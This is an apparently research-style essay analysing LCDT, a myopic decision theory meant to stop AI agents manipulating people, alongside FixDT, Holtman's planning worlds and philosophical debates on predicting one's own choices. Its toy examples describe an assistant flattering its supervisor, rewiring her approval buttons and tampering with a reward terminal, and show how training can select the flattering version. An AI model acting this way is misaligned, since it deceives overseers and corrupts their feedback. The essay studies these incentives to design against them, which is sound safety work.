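A designer could skip the learning and require that the own-action prior match what the agent then does. For the field, both p = 1 and p = 0 meet this requirement, because an agent that is certain it will plant does, and one that is certain it won't plant doesn't. A prior of exactly one third makes the two options equally good, so it is also correct if the agent plants in a third of seasons. With priors of 1, 0 and one third, the agent averages 2, 0 and two-thirds of a point per season in the real world. For the assistant with the conditional error check, the only matching prior is half and half.

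In richer settings it is harder to show that the agent can forecast itself accurately, because its behaviour depends on the forecast. Wyeth and colleagues criticise the original Self-AIXI proof for assuming that the agent's true policy is among those it considers, without constructing a set of policies for which this holds. They construct one using a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Their result shows that the self-model can give the agent's true policy some weight, but not which policy the agent should follow when forecasting any one of several would lead the agent to follow it.

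Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, proposes a rule for this choice. FixDT is short for fixed-point decision theory, and Demski credits several other people with the ideas behind it, including Scott Garrabrant, who named it. It applies where believing something helps to make it true. The agent starts with a function b, which takes each probability distribution p that it might adopt and gives the distribution that would then be accurate. The agent has to meet two conditions:

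1. It may adopt only a distribution that confirms itself, so that b(p) = p.
2. Among the distributions that do, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

In the field example, the agent would adopt p = 1 and plant. Demski suggests that an agent might not need a separate category of actions. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident enough that the motor will turn on, the robot can control the motor by choosing what to expect. *Agents as Webs of Beliefs*, a post from June 2026, takes up this suggestion in a broader account of agents.

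Demski requires b to be continuous, which guarantees that at least one distribution confirms itself. Without this condition there may be none. For example, suppose a sentence states that the agent gives it a probability below one half. Any probability below one half makes the sentence certainly true, and any other makes it certainly false, so no probability confirms itself. If a steep but continuous function replaces the jump, the agent can settle on a probability close to one half. The assistant with the error check is in much the same position.

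Choosing the best self-confirming forecast is easy if the agent already knows b, but Demski doubts that it could learn b from experience. He distinguishes forecasts that attract from forecasts that repel. In the field example, if the agent gives planting a probability slightly above one third, it plants, and its record moves further up. If it starts slightly below, its record moves down. So 0 and 1 attract while one third repels, and an agent that learns from its record will end up at 0 or 1. Demski warns that the attracting forecasts may be terrible and the repelling ones excellent. In the field, the best forecast, planting every season, does attract, but the agent can still end up never planting because that forecast attracts too.

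His other argument explains why an agent might stay at the bad forecast. Suppose the agent also considers the false hypothesis that it will plant with half the probability it forecasts. If this hypothesis has enough weight, p = 1 no longer looks self-confirming and the agent adopts p = 0. At p = 0, the false hypothesis and the true one both correctly predict every season that the agent won't plant, so the false one never loses weight.

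Demski presents these as reasons for pessimism, not as a proof. One reviewer of the post was more optimistic and saw nothing wrong with using only attracting forecasts. The reviewer described an agent that observes two systems, one that follows the agent's expectations and one that behaves like a fair coin, without knowing which is which. If the agent uses only attracting forecasts, the system it controls will show a bias towards what the agent expected, and the agent can learn which system that is. This is plausible, but it relies on the agent's behaviour producing evidence that separates the two hypotheses, and an agent that never plants produces no such evidence.

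FixDT was not designed to prevent manipulation, and its second condition could bring back influence that LCDT removes. Suppose a neighbour, instead of the agent's later self, harvests the field whenever he finds a crop, and the agent receives 3 points when he does. The numbers stay the same, so p = 0 and p = 1 are both self-confirming. FixDT selects p = 1 because the neighbour will respond to a crop by harvesting it, and an LCDT agent has to ignore that kind of consequence.

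This can happen only when more than one prior matches what the agent does. In the flattering-message case, the LCDT agent sends the plain message whatever its prior is, so the only prior that matches is the one that gives flattery zero probability. A designer might therefore use FixDT's rule for the agent's own later decisions but not for other people's.

Demski also considers biasing the forecasts towards good outcomes. He imagines a news network whose reports on failing banks can cause bank runs. When several reports would be accurate, the network publishes the one that leads to the fewest runs. But actual runs keep exceeding the forecasts by about 5%, which pushes the next forecasts up. The executives therefore ask reporters to publish figures 10% below their honest estimates. Demski objects that such figures are no longer really probabilities and that viewers can add the 10% back.

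Neither objection matters much for LCDT, because its distribution is already deliberately inaccurate and nobody outside the agent has to rely on it. A designer could set q to 0.5 permanently and the agent would plant every season. But the same value would not suit other projects. If a crop yields 1.8 points instead of 3, planting is worth −0.1 in the planning world, so the agent passes up a real gain of 0.8. An agent with q fixed at 0.5 might also repeatedly start a project that its later self will never finish, losing its investment every time.

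### Expecting the worst

Shimi and Hubinger also tried a variant called Nash LCDT. A Nash LCDT agent makes the same cuts as an LCDT agent but assumes that the other agents will make the decisions that give it the least utility, so there is no prior to estimate. In the field example, the agent assumes its later self will leave the crop to rot, so it never plants.

Shimi and Hubinger rejected this variant, Nash LCDT, partly because it often leaves the agent with no preference. For example, if the agent earns a point by giving the same answer as someone else, an opponent who cannot respond to its choice does the most harm by answering at random, so either answer has an even chance of earning the point. They found that Nash LCDT was indifferent in three of their test problems, including one where utility comes only from a human's approval, and they could not say what it would do. They also expected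 such pessimism to make an agent unproductive.

A related variant, Nash CDT, keeps the agent's influence on others and assumes they will use what they observe to harm the agent. Shimi and Hubinger thought this variant had the same problems and possibly worse ones.

Pessimism may also be dangerous, because an LCDT agent can still change what other people's decisions achieve. An agent that expects its later self to burn down the barn will give up up to 20 points for a lock, compared with 2 if it expects its later self to act at random. Pessimism also gives the assistant more reason to rewire its supervisor's buttons so that both mean "approve". The assistant scores 0.9 points if it rewires them. If its prior is that it never flatters, it expects the supervisor to approve half of its plain messages, so it gains 0.4 points by tampering. Under Nash LCDT, it expects her to reject everything, so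 it gains 0.9.

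## Whether the prior may depend on earlier events

Holtman asked whether the prior may depend on events before the decision. It can safely depend on any event that the agent's present action cannot affect. If it also depends on the action's descendants, the events that the action can affect, the agent may regain its reason to manipulate people.

The prior can safely depend on anything that happens before the agent's present decision, because that decision can't affect the past. Events after the present decision but before the later one that the planning world has to forecast may or may not be safe, depending on whether the present decision can affect them. For example, planting a field cannot cause a drought next month, but a message sent this morning can change the supervisor's mood this afternoon.

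### The descendant rule

Let D be the later decision and C the events that its substituted distribution depends on. The planning world settles C, then draws D from a distribution that depends only on C. If the agent takes action a, the probability of each value of D is:

P′(D if a) = Σ P(c) × P′(D given c)

where the sum runs over the possible values c. If no path of arrows leads from the action to C, P(c) is the same for every option. The other factor doesn't mention the action, so the whole sum is the same for every option too. The agent therefore cannot gain anything by changing D.

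Now suppose the distribution depends on M, which the action can affect:

P′(D if a) = Σ P(m if a) × P′(D given m)

The first factor now varies with the action. If D also varies with M, the agent can generally influence D by influencing M. The planning world again has a path from the action through M and D to the utility, so the agent may again have an instrumental control incentive.

The rule also applies to the prior over the assistant's own actions. A designer may let the assistant expect to flatter more often when the supervisor is busy, as long as the message it is considering cannot change how busy she is.

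Holtman uses the same kind of path to define indifference. If no path leads from the agent's decision through a descendant to the utility, the agent is indifferent to that descendant, meaning that replacing its distribution with any other would leave the expected utility unchanged. The descendant rule doesn't make the agent indifferent to the later decision in this sense. The later decision is no longer a descendant of the action, but it still affects the utility, so a better forecast of it can still improve the agent's plans.

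Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* makes a similar distinction for ordinary decisions. It proposes judging an option by how probable a good outcome is in the possible worlds where the agent takes that option and every fact the decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. LCDT also holds fixed other people's decisions, even though the agent's action may in fact affect them.

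### Using the season

In the field example, the agent loses 1 point for planting and gains 3 for harvesting a crop. Suppose that good and bad seasons are equally likely, and the agent knows which kind it faces before deciding whether to plant. Its later self sets out to harvest with probability 0.9 in a good season and 0.1 in a bad one, whatever the agent does now.

A prior that ignores the season puts the probability of a harvest at 0.5. Planting is then worth 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent plants every time. A prior that uses the season makes planting worth 1.7 in good seasons and −0.7 in bad ones, so the agent plants only in good ones:

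| Prior | Result in a good season | Result in a bad season | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the season | 1.7 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Uses the season | 1.7 | 0 | 0.85 |

The agent gains 0.35 points on average. It cannot change the season, so the gain comes only from judging better when to plant, not from influencing its later self.

Letting the prior depend on the season can help even if the agent doesn't know the season when it plants. Suppose good and bad seasons are equally likely, and the later self harvests with probability 0.9 in a good season and 0.1 in a bad one. A harvested crop yields 4 points in a good season and 2 in a bad one, and planting uses up 1.7 points. A prior that ignores the season multiplies the average yield of 3 by the average harvest probability of 0.5, which gives 1.5, so the agent doesn't plant. A prior that depends on the season reflects that the later self is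 more likely to harvest when the crop is worth more. The expected yield is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.9, and planting gains 0.2 points.

However, the rule gives the agent no reason to find out the season. In the original example, knowing the season is worth 0.35 points, so an ordinary planner would give up 0.1 points for a weather forecast. An LCDT agent would not, because the forecast is useful only if it changes the agent's later decision about planting, and the agent treats that decision as something it cannot influence.

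### Using the supervisor's mood

In the message example, the supervisor approves a flattering message with probability 0.9 and a plain one with probability 0.5, and flattery carries a penalty of 0.1 points. Suppose flattery works only through her mood. She is in a good mood with probability 0.9 after a flattering message and 0.1 after a plain one. She approves with probability 0.95 in a good mood and 0.45 otherwise.

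If the planning world lets her verdict depend on her mood, the probabilities of approval are:

- **Flattering message:** 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9
- **Plain message:** 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5

These are the original probabilities, so the full incentive to flatter has returned. After subtracting the penalty for flattery, the assistant compares 0.8 with 0.5 and flatters.

LCDT as originally defined would prevent this by cutting the arrow from her mood to her verdict. But a designer may treat mood as one of the verdict's "other causes", like her workload, and keep the arrow to improve the forecast. Even workload is safe to include only if the assistant cannot change it, for example by sending her more reports.

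The incentive can also return through the own-action prior, even if mood has no effect on the verdict. Suppose the supervisor responds directly to the message, and her mood is only a sign of which message she received. The prior probability of flattery is 0.5. If the designer updates it on her mood, it rises to 0.9 when her mood is good and falls to 0.1 when it is bad. The forecast of approval is then 0.86 in a good mood and 0.54 in a bad one.

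The assistant sees that flattery would probably put her in a good mood and so raise the forecast. In the planning world, flattery now gives a 0.828 chance of approval and a plain message gives 0.572. The difference of about 0.26 is smaller than the original 0.4 but still larger than the 0.1 penalty for flattery. CDT ignores merely evidential links, but this does not prevent the problem, because in this planning world the message causes the mood and the mood determines the forecast.

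The designer can often keep some of the information in the supervisor's mood by making the forecast depend on causes of that mood that the message cannot affect. For example, if she is more cheerful after a good night's sleep, the forecast can depend on how she slept.

The designer also has to check the rule against the model the agent actually plans with. Suppose someone draws a graph with no arrow from the message to the mood and concludes that the prior can safely depend on mood. If the agent plans with that graph, the mistake creates no incentive to flatter, because the agent doesn't know about the connection either. But if the agent has learned a better model that includes the connection, it can use flattery to influence the prior.

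### When the forecast contradicts the plan

A forecast that ignores what the action has changed can also cause problems. In Collman's example, an agent can burn a kite. If the forecast of the owner's behaviour ignores this, the planning world may contain an owner who is still flying the burnt kite. But if the forecast depends on whether the kite exists, the agent can influence the owner by burning it.

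In the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Byrnes asked how an agent could treat a person's decision as independent of its action when the action changes which options the person has. Shimi replied that the agent averages over those options too, using its prior over its own actions. Collman then worked through a case where the prior assigns a 10% probability to burning the kite. The owner therefore has a 90% chance of being able to move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily, and a 10% chance of only being able to gesture. If the owner picks evenly among the available options, the chance that the owner steers the kite is 60%. The agent has to use that 60% even when it considers burning the kite.

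Collman called such a model incoherent. Shimi thought it was coherent once the agent had cut its causal graph. In his account, the agent uses its full knowledge to draw the graph, cuts it, and then decides using only what is left, which excludes the knowledge that would reveal the contradiction. Byrnes objected that an agent able to build a causal model should notice that arrows are missing. Hubinger answered that the agent knows about the missing arrows but gives them no weight when it decides. He also argued that the agent would not choose to abandon LCDT, because it would not believe that modifying itself could achieve anything.

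Some of this disagreement is about the word "incoherent". Collman later told Holtman he meant only that the model does not clearly correspond to any possible real world, and agreed that it was internally coherent. If the model records only the owner's hand movements, as in Holtman's picture of a person miming, the behaviour after the fire is very unlikely but not impossible.

Whether the agent makes good decisions in such a world is a separate problem. Holtman warned that it can make poor ones, since the rules in a learned model may be unreliable in situations far from the training data. He saw coherence as a matter of degree, and considered his own planning worlds more plausible than LCDT's because they mainly change the modelled agent's software and leave the physical world as it is.

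Hubinger accepted the oddity and asked what harm it would do. Collman suggested that the agent might delete itself to free disk space. Suppose the space is worth 0.1 points and the agent's later self would earn 5 points by finishing a report. In the planning world, the later self finishes the report even if the agent deletes itself, so deletion raises the total from 5 to 5.1. In the real world, deletion leaves the report unfinished and lowers the total from 5 to 0.1.

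Hubinger again answered that developers could correct this in training. Collman agreed that LCDT probably prevents deception, but doubted that developers could find an agent that behaves well in training if it will accept any amount of damage to other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere.

The problem may also affect simulations, which were Hubinger's main intended use for LCDT. Collman noted that a simulation of people would probably have parts that count as agents. If the LCDT agent adjusts the simulation, it might expect a result with probability 0.99 through one path but have to assume 0.5 through another that passes through a simulated agent. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern, but he thought it would arise only if the simulation actually ran agents inside itself, not if it predicted their behavior in some other way.

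Collman proposed a repair in which the designer adds a variable immediately after the agent's action. This variable predicts which options other people will have, and the designer deduces the rest of the planning world from it as far as possible. LCDT treats the variable as part of an agent and cuts the action's influence on it. In the kite example, the owner now has a 90% chance of being able to fly the kite whatever the agent does, so the kite must survive with the same probability. The planning world is consistent again, but the agent believes that trying to burn the kite will have no effect.

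However, most useful actions also change somebody's options. Planting a field gives the later self the option of harvesting a crop, so under this repair the agent would have to believe that planting does not affect whether there is a crop. It would then never plant, because planting loses it a point and appears to achieve nothing. Collman recognised this problem and did not think the repair would prevent harmful side effects.

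### Updating the prior between decisions

An agent that makes many decisions can update its forecasts before each one. In Holtman's designs, the agent can build a new planning world at every step from a record of past states and its own past actions. Each new prior then depends only on events that the next action cannot change, but many of those events result from the agent's earlier actions.

Suppose the assistant uses a flattering template on Monday because it is quicker than writing a plain message, not because it expects flattery to work. On Tuesday, the supervisor is in a good mood. The assistant can now write a proposal, which loses it 0.75 points and earns it 1 if she approves. An updated prior gives a 0.95 chance of approval, so the proposal has an expected value of 0.2 points and the assistant writes it. If she were in a bad mood, the chance would be only 0.45 and the assistant would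 not write it, so it has benefited from Monday's flattery without planning to.

This is safe only if Monday's planning world leaves out Tuesday's update. Suppose a designer made Monday's plan more accurate by including the fact that the assistant will check the supervisor's mood on Tuesday and decide accordingly. Monday's message affects that mood, and flattery would give the assistant a 0.9 chance of a proposal worth 0.2 points, compared with a 0.1 chance after a plain message. The difference is worth 0.16 points, so the assistant would give up 0.1 points on Monday to flatter her. To avoid this, each planning world has to use its current forecast for all later decisions, even though the agent will replace that forecast at the next step.

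Updating can also happen by accident within a single decision. Holtman warned in his comment that some algorithms solve a one-off game by playing it repeatedly in simulation, and that this might update the prior. In the football example, such an algorithm could let the simulated goalkeeper learn from the agent's simulated kicks. The goalkeeper's forecast would then depend on the option the agent was testing. Holtman expected that solving the game analytically or by random sampling would avoid the problem.

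A designer could instead set the prior before the agent starts work and never update it. The agent could then not influence the prior, but the prior would gradually go out of date. If it kept the probability of approval at 0.5, the assistant would never write a proposal, even when the supervisor was in a good mood.

A compromise would be to update the prior only on events that none of the agent's past actions could have affected, such as the weather or a workload set by someone else. The assistant then could not benefit even from accidental influence. After months of working together, though, the assistant may have affected nearly everything about the supervisor in some way. Ordinary updating between decisions is enough if the aim is only to remove the incentive to manipulate.

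### What training can select

Even if none of an agent's plans involve manipulation, training may still make its behaviour manipulative. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, describes an agent that imitates a person and gives no weight to future rewards. It would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later. This describes what the agent aims at in a single step, but training can favour behaviour because of its long-term results, even if the agent never aimed at them.

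Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge a version of this problem. They cite work by Krueger and colleagues showing that placing no weight on an agent's future rewards does not completely remove its incentives for longer-term behaviour.

LCDT could face the same difficulty wherever options score equally in its planning world. Suppose the assistant's points come only from the supervisor's approval, with no penalty for compliments. The assistant expects the same approval whether or not it includes a compliment, so it has no preference. One version of the program happens to include compliments and another does not. With the probabilities used earlier, the supervisor approves about 90 of every 100 reports from the first version and 50 from the second. If the developers keep the version with more approvals, they will have selected the one that flatters, even though neither version planned to influence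 anyone.

The same can happen when developers choose what the prior depends on. In the message example, an assistant whose forecast uses the supervisor's mood flatters her and averages 0.8 points, while one whose forecast ignores her mood sends plain messages and averages 0.5. If the developers choose the inputs that earn the most points, they will choose the unsafe forecast. They should rule out all descendants of the action as inputs before using real-world results to compare the remaining forecasts.

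In principle, developers could instead reward a program for taking exactly the actions that a planner with a safe planning world would take. The program would then gain nothing from the extra approvals that flattery brings. Holtman notes that such a reward could in theory turn an ordinary reinforcement learner into any of his planners, but warns that the training might take impractically long.

### A new variable that reads earlier values

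Holtman's alternative to LCDT's averaging cuts the arrows leaving the later decision instead of the arrows entering it. He adds in his comment that the new variable that replaces the decision could use earlier values to make better predictions.

Holtman describes these inputs as values from before "the agent action(s)", but doesn't specify which actions he means. The descendant rule requires that the present action cannot affect them. The new variable may therefore depend on the supervisor's mood before the message arrives, but not on her mood afterwards.

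Suppose it forecasts approval with probability 0.95 if she was already in a good mood and 0.45 if she was not. A plain message is then worth 0.95 or 0.45 points and a flattering one 0.85 or 0.35, so the assistant sends the plain message in both cases.

Holtman uses an earlier value this way when designing an agent whose reward function people can change through an input terminal. In his example, the agent can make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a new reward function that yields an enormous reward at the next step. An agent that plans with the terminal's future values takes over the terminal. In the safer design, the planning world calculates all future rewards using the terminal's current value. Tampering would then forfeit the reward for 10 paperclips without increasing later rewards, so the agent makes the paperclips.

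The new variable does not need an explicit own-action prior, but the data can introduce one. If the designer estimates the approval rate from past messages, the estimate depends on how often the assistant flattered in them. If half of the messages contained flattery, the supervisor would have approved 70% of them, the same rate LCDT's averaging gives for a prior of one half. By choosing which records to use, the designer in effect chooses an own-action prior.

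The designer must also cut every arrow from the verdict, not only the one leading directly to the assistant's points. If the verdict still affects the supervisor's manager, and the manager can affect the assistant's points, the assistant may flatter the supervisor to influence the manager. More generally, the people in the planning world still react to what happens there. Holtman reports simulations of a design like the one with the input terminal in which the modelled people physically attacked the agent because their terminal did not work. These simulated attacks had complicated effects on the agent's actions in the real world.

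This construction also does not repair the kite example. When the agent considers burning the kite, the modelled owner can react realistically, gesturing in anger, but that reaction has no further effects. The new variable depends only on what was true before the fire, so it may still be steering the kite.

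## Predicting one's own later choices in philosophy and economics

An own-action prior assigns a probability to each action the agent might take next. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether a person can have such probabilities while she is still deciding. Most agree that she can predict her later choices. Economists have studied how people plan around those predictions and what they lose when the predictions are wrong.

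### Probabilities for the choice at hand

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a decision model should not assign probabilities to the acts a person is choosing between. The person chooses the act she likes most, and how much she likes an act depends on the results she expects and how much she would like them, not on how probable the act is. Nobody could infer that probability from her choices or preferences either, so Spohn sees no sense in attributing one to her.

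The ban also covers the unconditional probability of anything that depends on the act. Suppose Ada is deciding whether to walk to the station or take the bus. She will miss her train with probability 0.8 if she walks and 0.2 if she takes the bus. If she also sets her overall probability of missing it at 0.5, she implicitly assigns walking a probability of (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. Spohn therefore allows her the two conditional probabilities but not the overall one.

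The distribution that LCDT substitutes is an overall probability of this kind, because it averages over what the agent might do now. If Spohn is right, an agent that is still deciding has no such probability among its beliefs. A designer could still stipulate one, since an agent can plan with a probability it doesn't believe.

Isaac Levi defended the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", though his position is milder than the slogan. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he accepts that a person could assign probabilities to her own options without contradicting herself, but he considers such probabilities useless for deciding.

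Some versions of causal decision theory (CDT) include these probabilities, but they can still make no difference to the choice. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines a reliable predictor who filled two boxes yesterday. He put $100 in each if he foresaw that you would take the left box, and $10 in each if he foresaw that you would take the right. Suppose you think you are 70% likely to take the left box. Under CDT, each box is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = $73. A different probability would change both values equally, as the prior did in the flattering message case.

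### The betting arguments

Probability theorists often measure how strongly someone believes something by the bets she would accept. If a bet pays $100 when it rains, and she is equally willing to buy or sell it for $45, her betting rate for rain is 45%, and they take this to be her probability of rain.

Spohn argues that bets on one's own acts don't work this way. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs the argument with numbers. Suppose a person prefers act B to act A unless doing A would gain her more than 4. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A would gain her 5, so she buys it and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 would gain her only 2, so she declines. Both bets cost two-thirds of their payout, but her decision depends on the gain and not on this ratio, so she has no betting rate for A.

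Levi's argument goes further. Suppose act A is worth 5 points to her and act B is worth 3, and someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she chooses A, at a price P. She now has four options:

| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Does A | 15 − P | 5 |
| Does B | 3 − P | 3 |

If the bet costs 10 or less, taking it and doing A is at least as good as any other option. She would therefore pay the full 10, so her betting rate is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she must be certain that she will do A.

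Levi adds that an act is not an option for someone who is certain she won't do it. It follows that B was never an option. The same reasoning applies to every inferior act, so the only options anyone has are the best ones, and a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi concludes that an agent should not assign probabilities to her own options.

Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate. If he is unsure whether he will change lanes, he shouldn't accelerate. Similarly, a person with any doubt about doing A shouldn't pay 10 for a bet that returns at most 10.

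Levi replies that this doubt doesn't arise in his example. Doing A and taking the bet is a single option that she controls, so if she chooses it, she will do both. If she has to judge the bet by itself, as a forecast, she is no longer deliberating about A, and Levi agrees that she can then assign a probability to doing A.

Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating person lacks betting rates for her options, but he blames the method of measurement. Offering her a bet on A gives her a new reason to do A, so it changes the probability it was supposed to reveal. He suggests having her agree to a price before she knows whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Suppose she thinks she is 70% likely to do A, and the bet pays 10 if she does. At a price of 6 she expects to lose 1 if she has to sell, and at a price of 8 she expects to lose 1 if she has to buy. If she guards against the worse case,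 she will agree only to a price of 7, which reveals the 70%. While she has no idea whether she will buy or sell, the agreement gives her no reason to do A or to avoid it.

Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never so completely uncertain about which side they will get. The test also depends on a disputed rule for choosing under uncertainty, and under Levi's own rule she would reject the agreement. Still, the test shows that a probability for one's own act could have some connection with betting, which is all Rabinowicz needs.

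### What such a probability could be for

Spohn's simpler argument, that these probabilities have no use, doesn't depend on bets. Rabinowicz answers first that uselessness is no reason to discard a belief. A person may have had good evidence yesterday that she would choose A today, and she doesn't lose that evidence when she starts deliberating. A defender of Spohn could reply that the mind keeps the forecast away from the part that chooses, but Rabinowicz sees no need for this if the forecast does no harm.

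He also thinks it can be useful. Someone who considers an unattractive option very unlikely can spend less time thinking about it. Forecasts also help explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man believes Death is waiting for him in one of two cities and is good at predicting where he will go. As he leans towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he leans back towards the other. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) uses this sort of feedback loop as a general model of deliberation, in which a person repeatedly revises the probabilities of her own acts, what those acts indicate about the world, and how good each act looks. Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that decision theory is not a theory of how people deliberate and is unsuited to that task.

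James Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, takes a middle position. He agrees that beliefs about one's own acts do nothing to justify an act, but argues that they help to cause it. A person can't see herself as fully free to walk unless she believes that deciding to walk will make her walk, and she can't reach a considered decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding. Joyce thinks these beliefs seem paradoxical because they are self-fulfilling.

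In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) uses probability theory to argue against the thesis. Suppose you expect to have wine with dinner and think this afternoon that you are 50% likely to choose red. According to Levi and Spohn, that probability should vanish when you start choosing and come back once you have chosen. But you have learned nothing new about wine or yourself, and on the standard view, people should revise probabilities only in response to evidence. Hájek also finds it natural for the probability to change during deliberation. If you are choosing between two jobs and one employer offers $10,000 more, you become more likely to take that job even before you finish deliberating.

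Even certainty may be compatible with deciding. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) describes a person whose best friend confidently predicts that she will adopt a child. She trusts her friend, so she believes it too, but she still has to decide because she hasn't worked through her own reasons. As those reasons become clear to her, her confidence in the prediction can only grow. Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that no decision of yours will affect, and only the second makes deciding pointless.

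Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, think that part of the dispute is about words such as "credence" (degree of belief), and that the thesis has a valid core. This seems fair, since Levi accepts that the probabilities are coherent and Joyce accepts that they don't justify anything. The remaining question is whether a theory of choice should include probabilities that play no part in justifying a choice. This matters less for a fixed prior than it first appears, because the prior has its effect through later decisions.

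### Why later choices are different

In the 1977 paper, Spohn considers someone who says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn takes this to mean that he is unlikely to face a situation where shorts would be the best choice, such as being offered 1,000 marks to wear them. The remark makes sense only while the decision is some way off. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn later said explicitly that people can assign probabilities to their future acts but not to their present ones.

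Levi agrees and, in a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, allows an agent to regard his own later choices just as he regards other people's. At the first stage of a problem, the agent can assign probabilities to what he will choose at the second stage if he does A now, and to what he will choose if he does B.

Planning often requires predicting one's own later choices. Rabinowicz gives an example with two players, here called Ann and Bob. Ann can stop the game at once, which gives each of them 9. If she continues, Bob can either end the game with nothing for either of them or pass the move back to her. Ann then chooses between nothing for both and 10 for both. Continuing is best if she will choose the 10. But if the probability that she will do so is s, continuing is worth at most 10s, so she should stop unless she is more than 90% sure of her own later choice.

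The permission to predict ends where an own-action prior operates. If a later choice depends on the present one, an overall probability for the later choice implies a probability for the present one, as with Ada's train. Hájek uses this as an objection to the thesis. If you are choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight, and you believe you will choose the same way next Tuesday, then you may not have a probability for next Tuesday's dinner either, which he finds hard to accept. Levi can still allow you to forecast that you will choose pizza on Tuesday if you choose it tonight, and likewise for Chinese food. These conditional forecasts are enough for an ordinary planner, but LCDT needs the overall probability.

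Levi also concludes that a person who can only predict her later choices cannot now choose a complete plan, which specifies a choice for every situation that might arise. She can take the first step, but what she does afterwards depends on what she wants and decides at that point. Economists often treat such a plan as if a person could select it all at once.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

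Suppose Nora has an exam tomorrow. At six o'clock she chooses between joining friends at a pub and revising in a café, and at ten she will choose between going home and staying until midnight. At six, she values the four possible evenings as follows:

| | Goes home at ten | Stays until midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Pub | 5 | 0 |
| Café | 3 | 4 |

Her best plan is to enjoy the pub and leave at ten. In the café, it is to stay and revise. But her preferences will have changed by ten. In the pub she will want to stay, and in the café she will be bored and want to go home.

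Robert Strotz analysed this kind of conflict in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56). He studied people who plan their spending over time and later want to depart from the plan, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Some fail to foresee this change. Those who do foresee it can bind themselves in advance, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, a strategy he called consistent planning.

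A naive planner assumes that her later self will follow today's plan. If Nora is naive, she goes to the pub expecting 5 points, but stays until midnight and gets 0. A sophisticated planner predicts her later choice correctly and works backwards from it. If Nora is sophisticated, she sees that the pub will give her 0 and the café 3, so she goes to the café. *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (Peter Hammond, 1976) illustrates the difference with a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but who will not want to stop once he has tried it. He becomes addicted if he is naive, but if he is sophisticated he foresees this and never tries the drug.

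Edward McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defends a different response called resolute choice. A resolute person makes the best plan and then keeps to it because she decided on it. If Nora is resolute, she goes to the pub, leaves at ten and gets the full 5 points. McClennen's main argument is that resolute people do better by their own standards than sophisticated ones, who have to give up good plans or spend resources to restrict themselves.

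Resolution is hard to justify at ten o'clock, when Nora would rather stay and has already enjoyed most of the benefit of having been resolute. An adviser who looked only at what she wanted from then on would tell her to stay. McClennen has to treat her earlier decision as a reason in itself, and many decision theorists don't accept that it is one. Resolution also helps only people who can follow through. If Nora intends to be resolute but stays anyway, she has done no better than if she were naive.

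Hieronymi notes that confidence in one's future resolve can be an important reason to start on a difficult course, such as becoming a whistle-blower. Her example of the opposite case is Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends a compromise on which people like him may use such predictions when deciding, but what they ought to do if they were fully rational and strong-willed still has some weight. So a sophisticated Nora may have good reason to choose the café, but it still matters that she ought to be able to leave a pub at ten.

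All three approaches let the later choice depend on the present act. A naive Nora expects to go home from the pub and stay in the café, while a sophisticated Nora expects to stay in the pub and go home from the café. A resolute Nora plans to do what the naive one expects, and does it. A fixed prior removes this dependence, so Nora would have to assume the same probability r of going home at ten wherever she spends the evening. The pub is then worth 5r and the café 3r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − r, so she chooses the pub if r is above two-thirds.

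In reality she goes home at ten only if she is in the café, so r equals her prior probability of choosing the café. Under LCDT's averaging, the pub perversely looks better the more strongly she expects to choose the café. Once she is more than two-thirds sure of the café, she goes to the pub and gets 0. If she learned the prior from her own record, she would choose the café on about two-thirds of such evenings and average 2 points, compared with 3 for the sophisticated planner.

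The restriction also removes a sophisticated planner's reason to influence her own later choices. Nora would give up as much as 2 points for a friend who could make her want to leave the pub at ten, since the evening would then be worth 5 instead of the café's 3. With a fixed prior she would give up nothing, because she would have to assume that the friend can't change her decision. Her reason for hiring the friend is an incentive to manipulate, even though she wants to influence only herself.

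### Partial naivety

Few people are completely naive or completely sophisticated. *Choice and Procrastination* (Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, 2001) models people who know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it. A person multiplies the value of everything that happens after today by a weight β, which is less than 1, and believes she will use the weight β̂ in the future. She is sophisticated if β̂ equals β, naive if β̂ is 1, and partially naive if β̂ is between the two.

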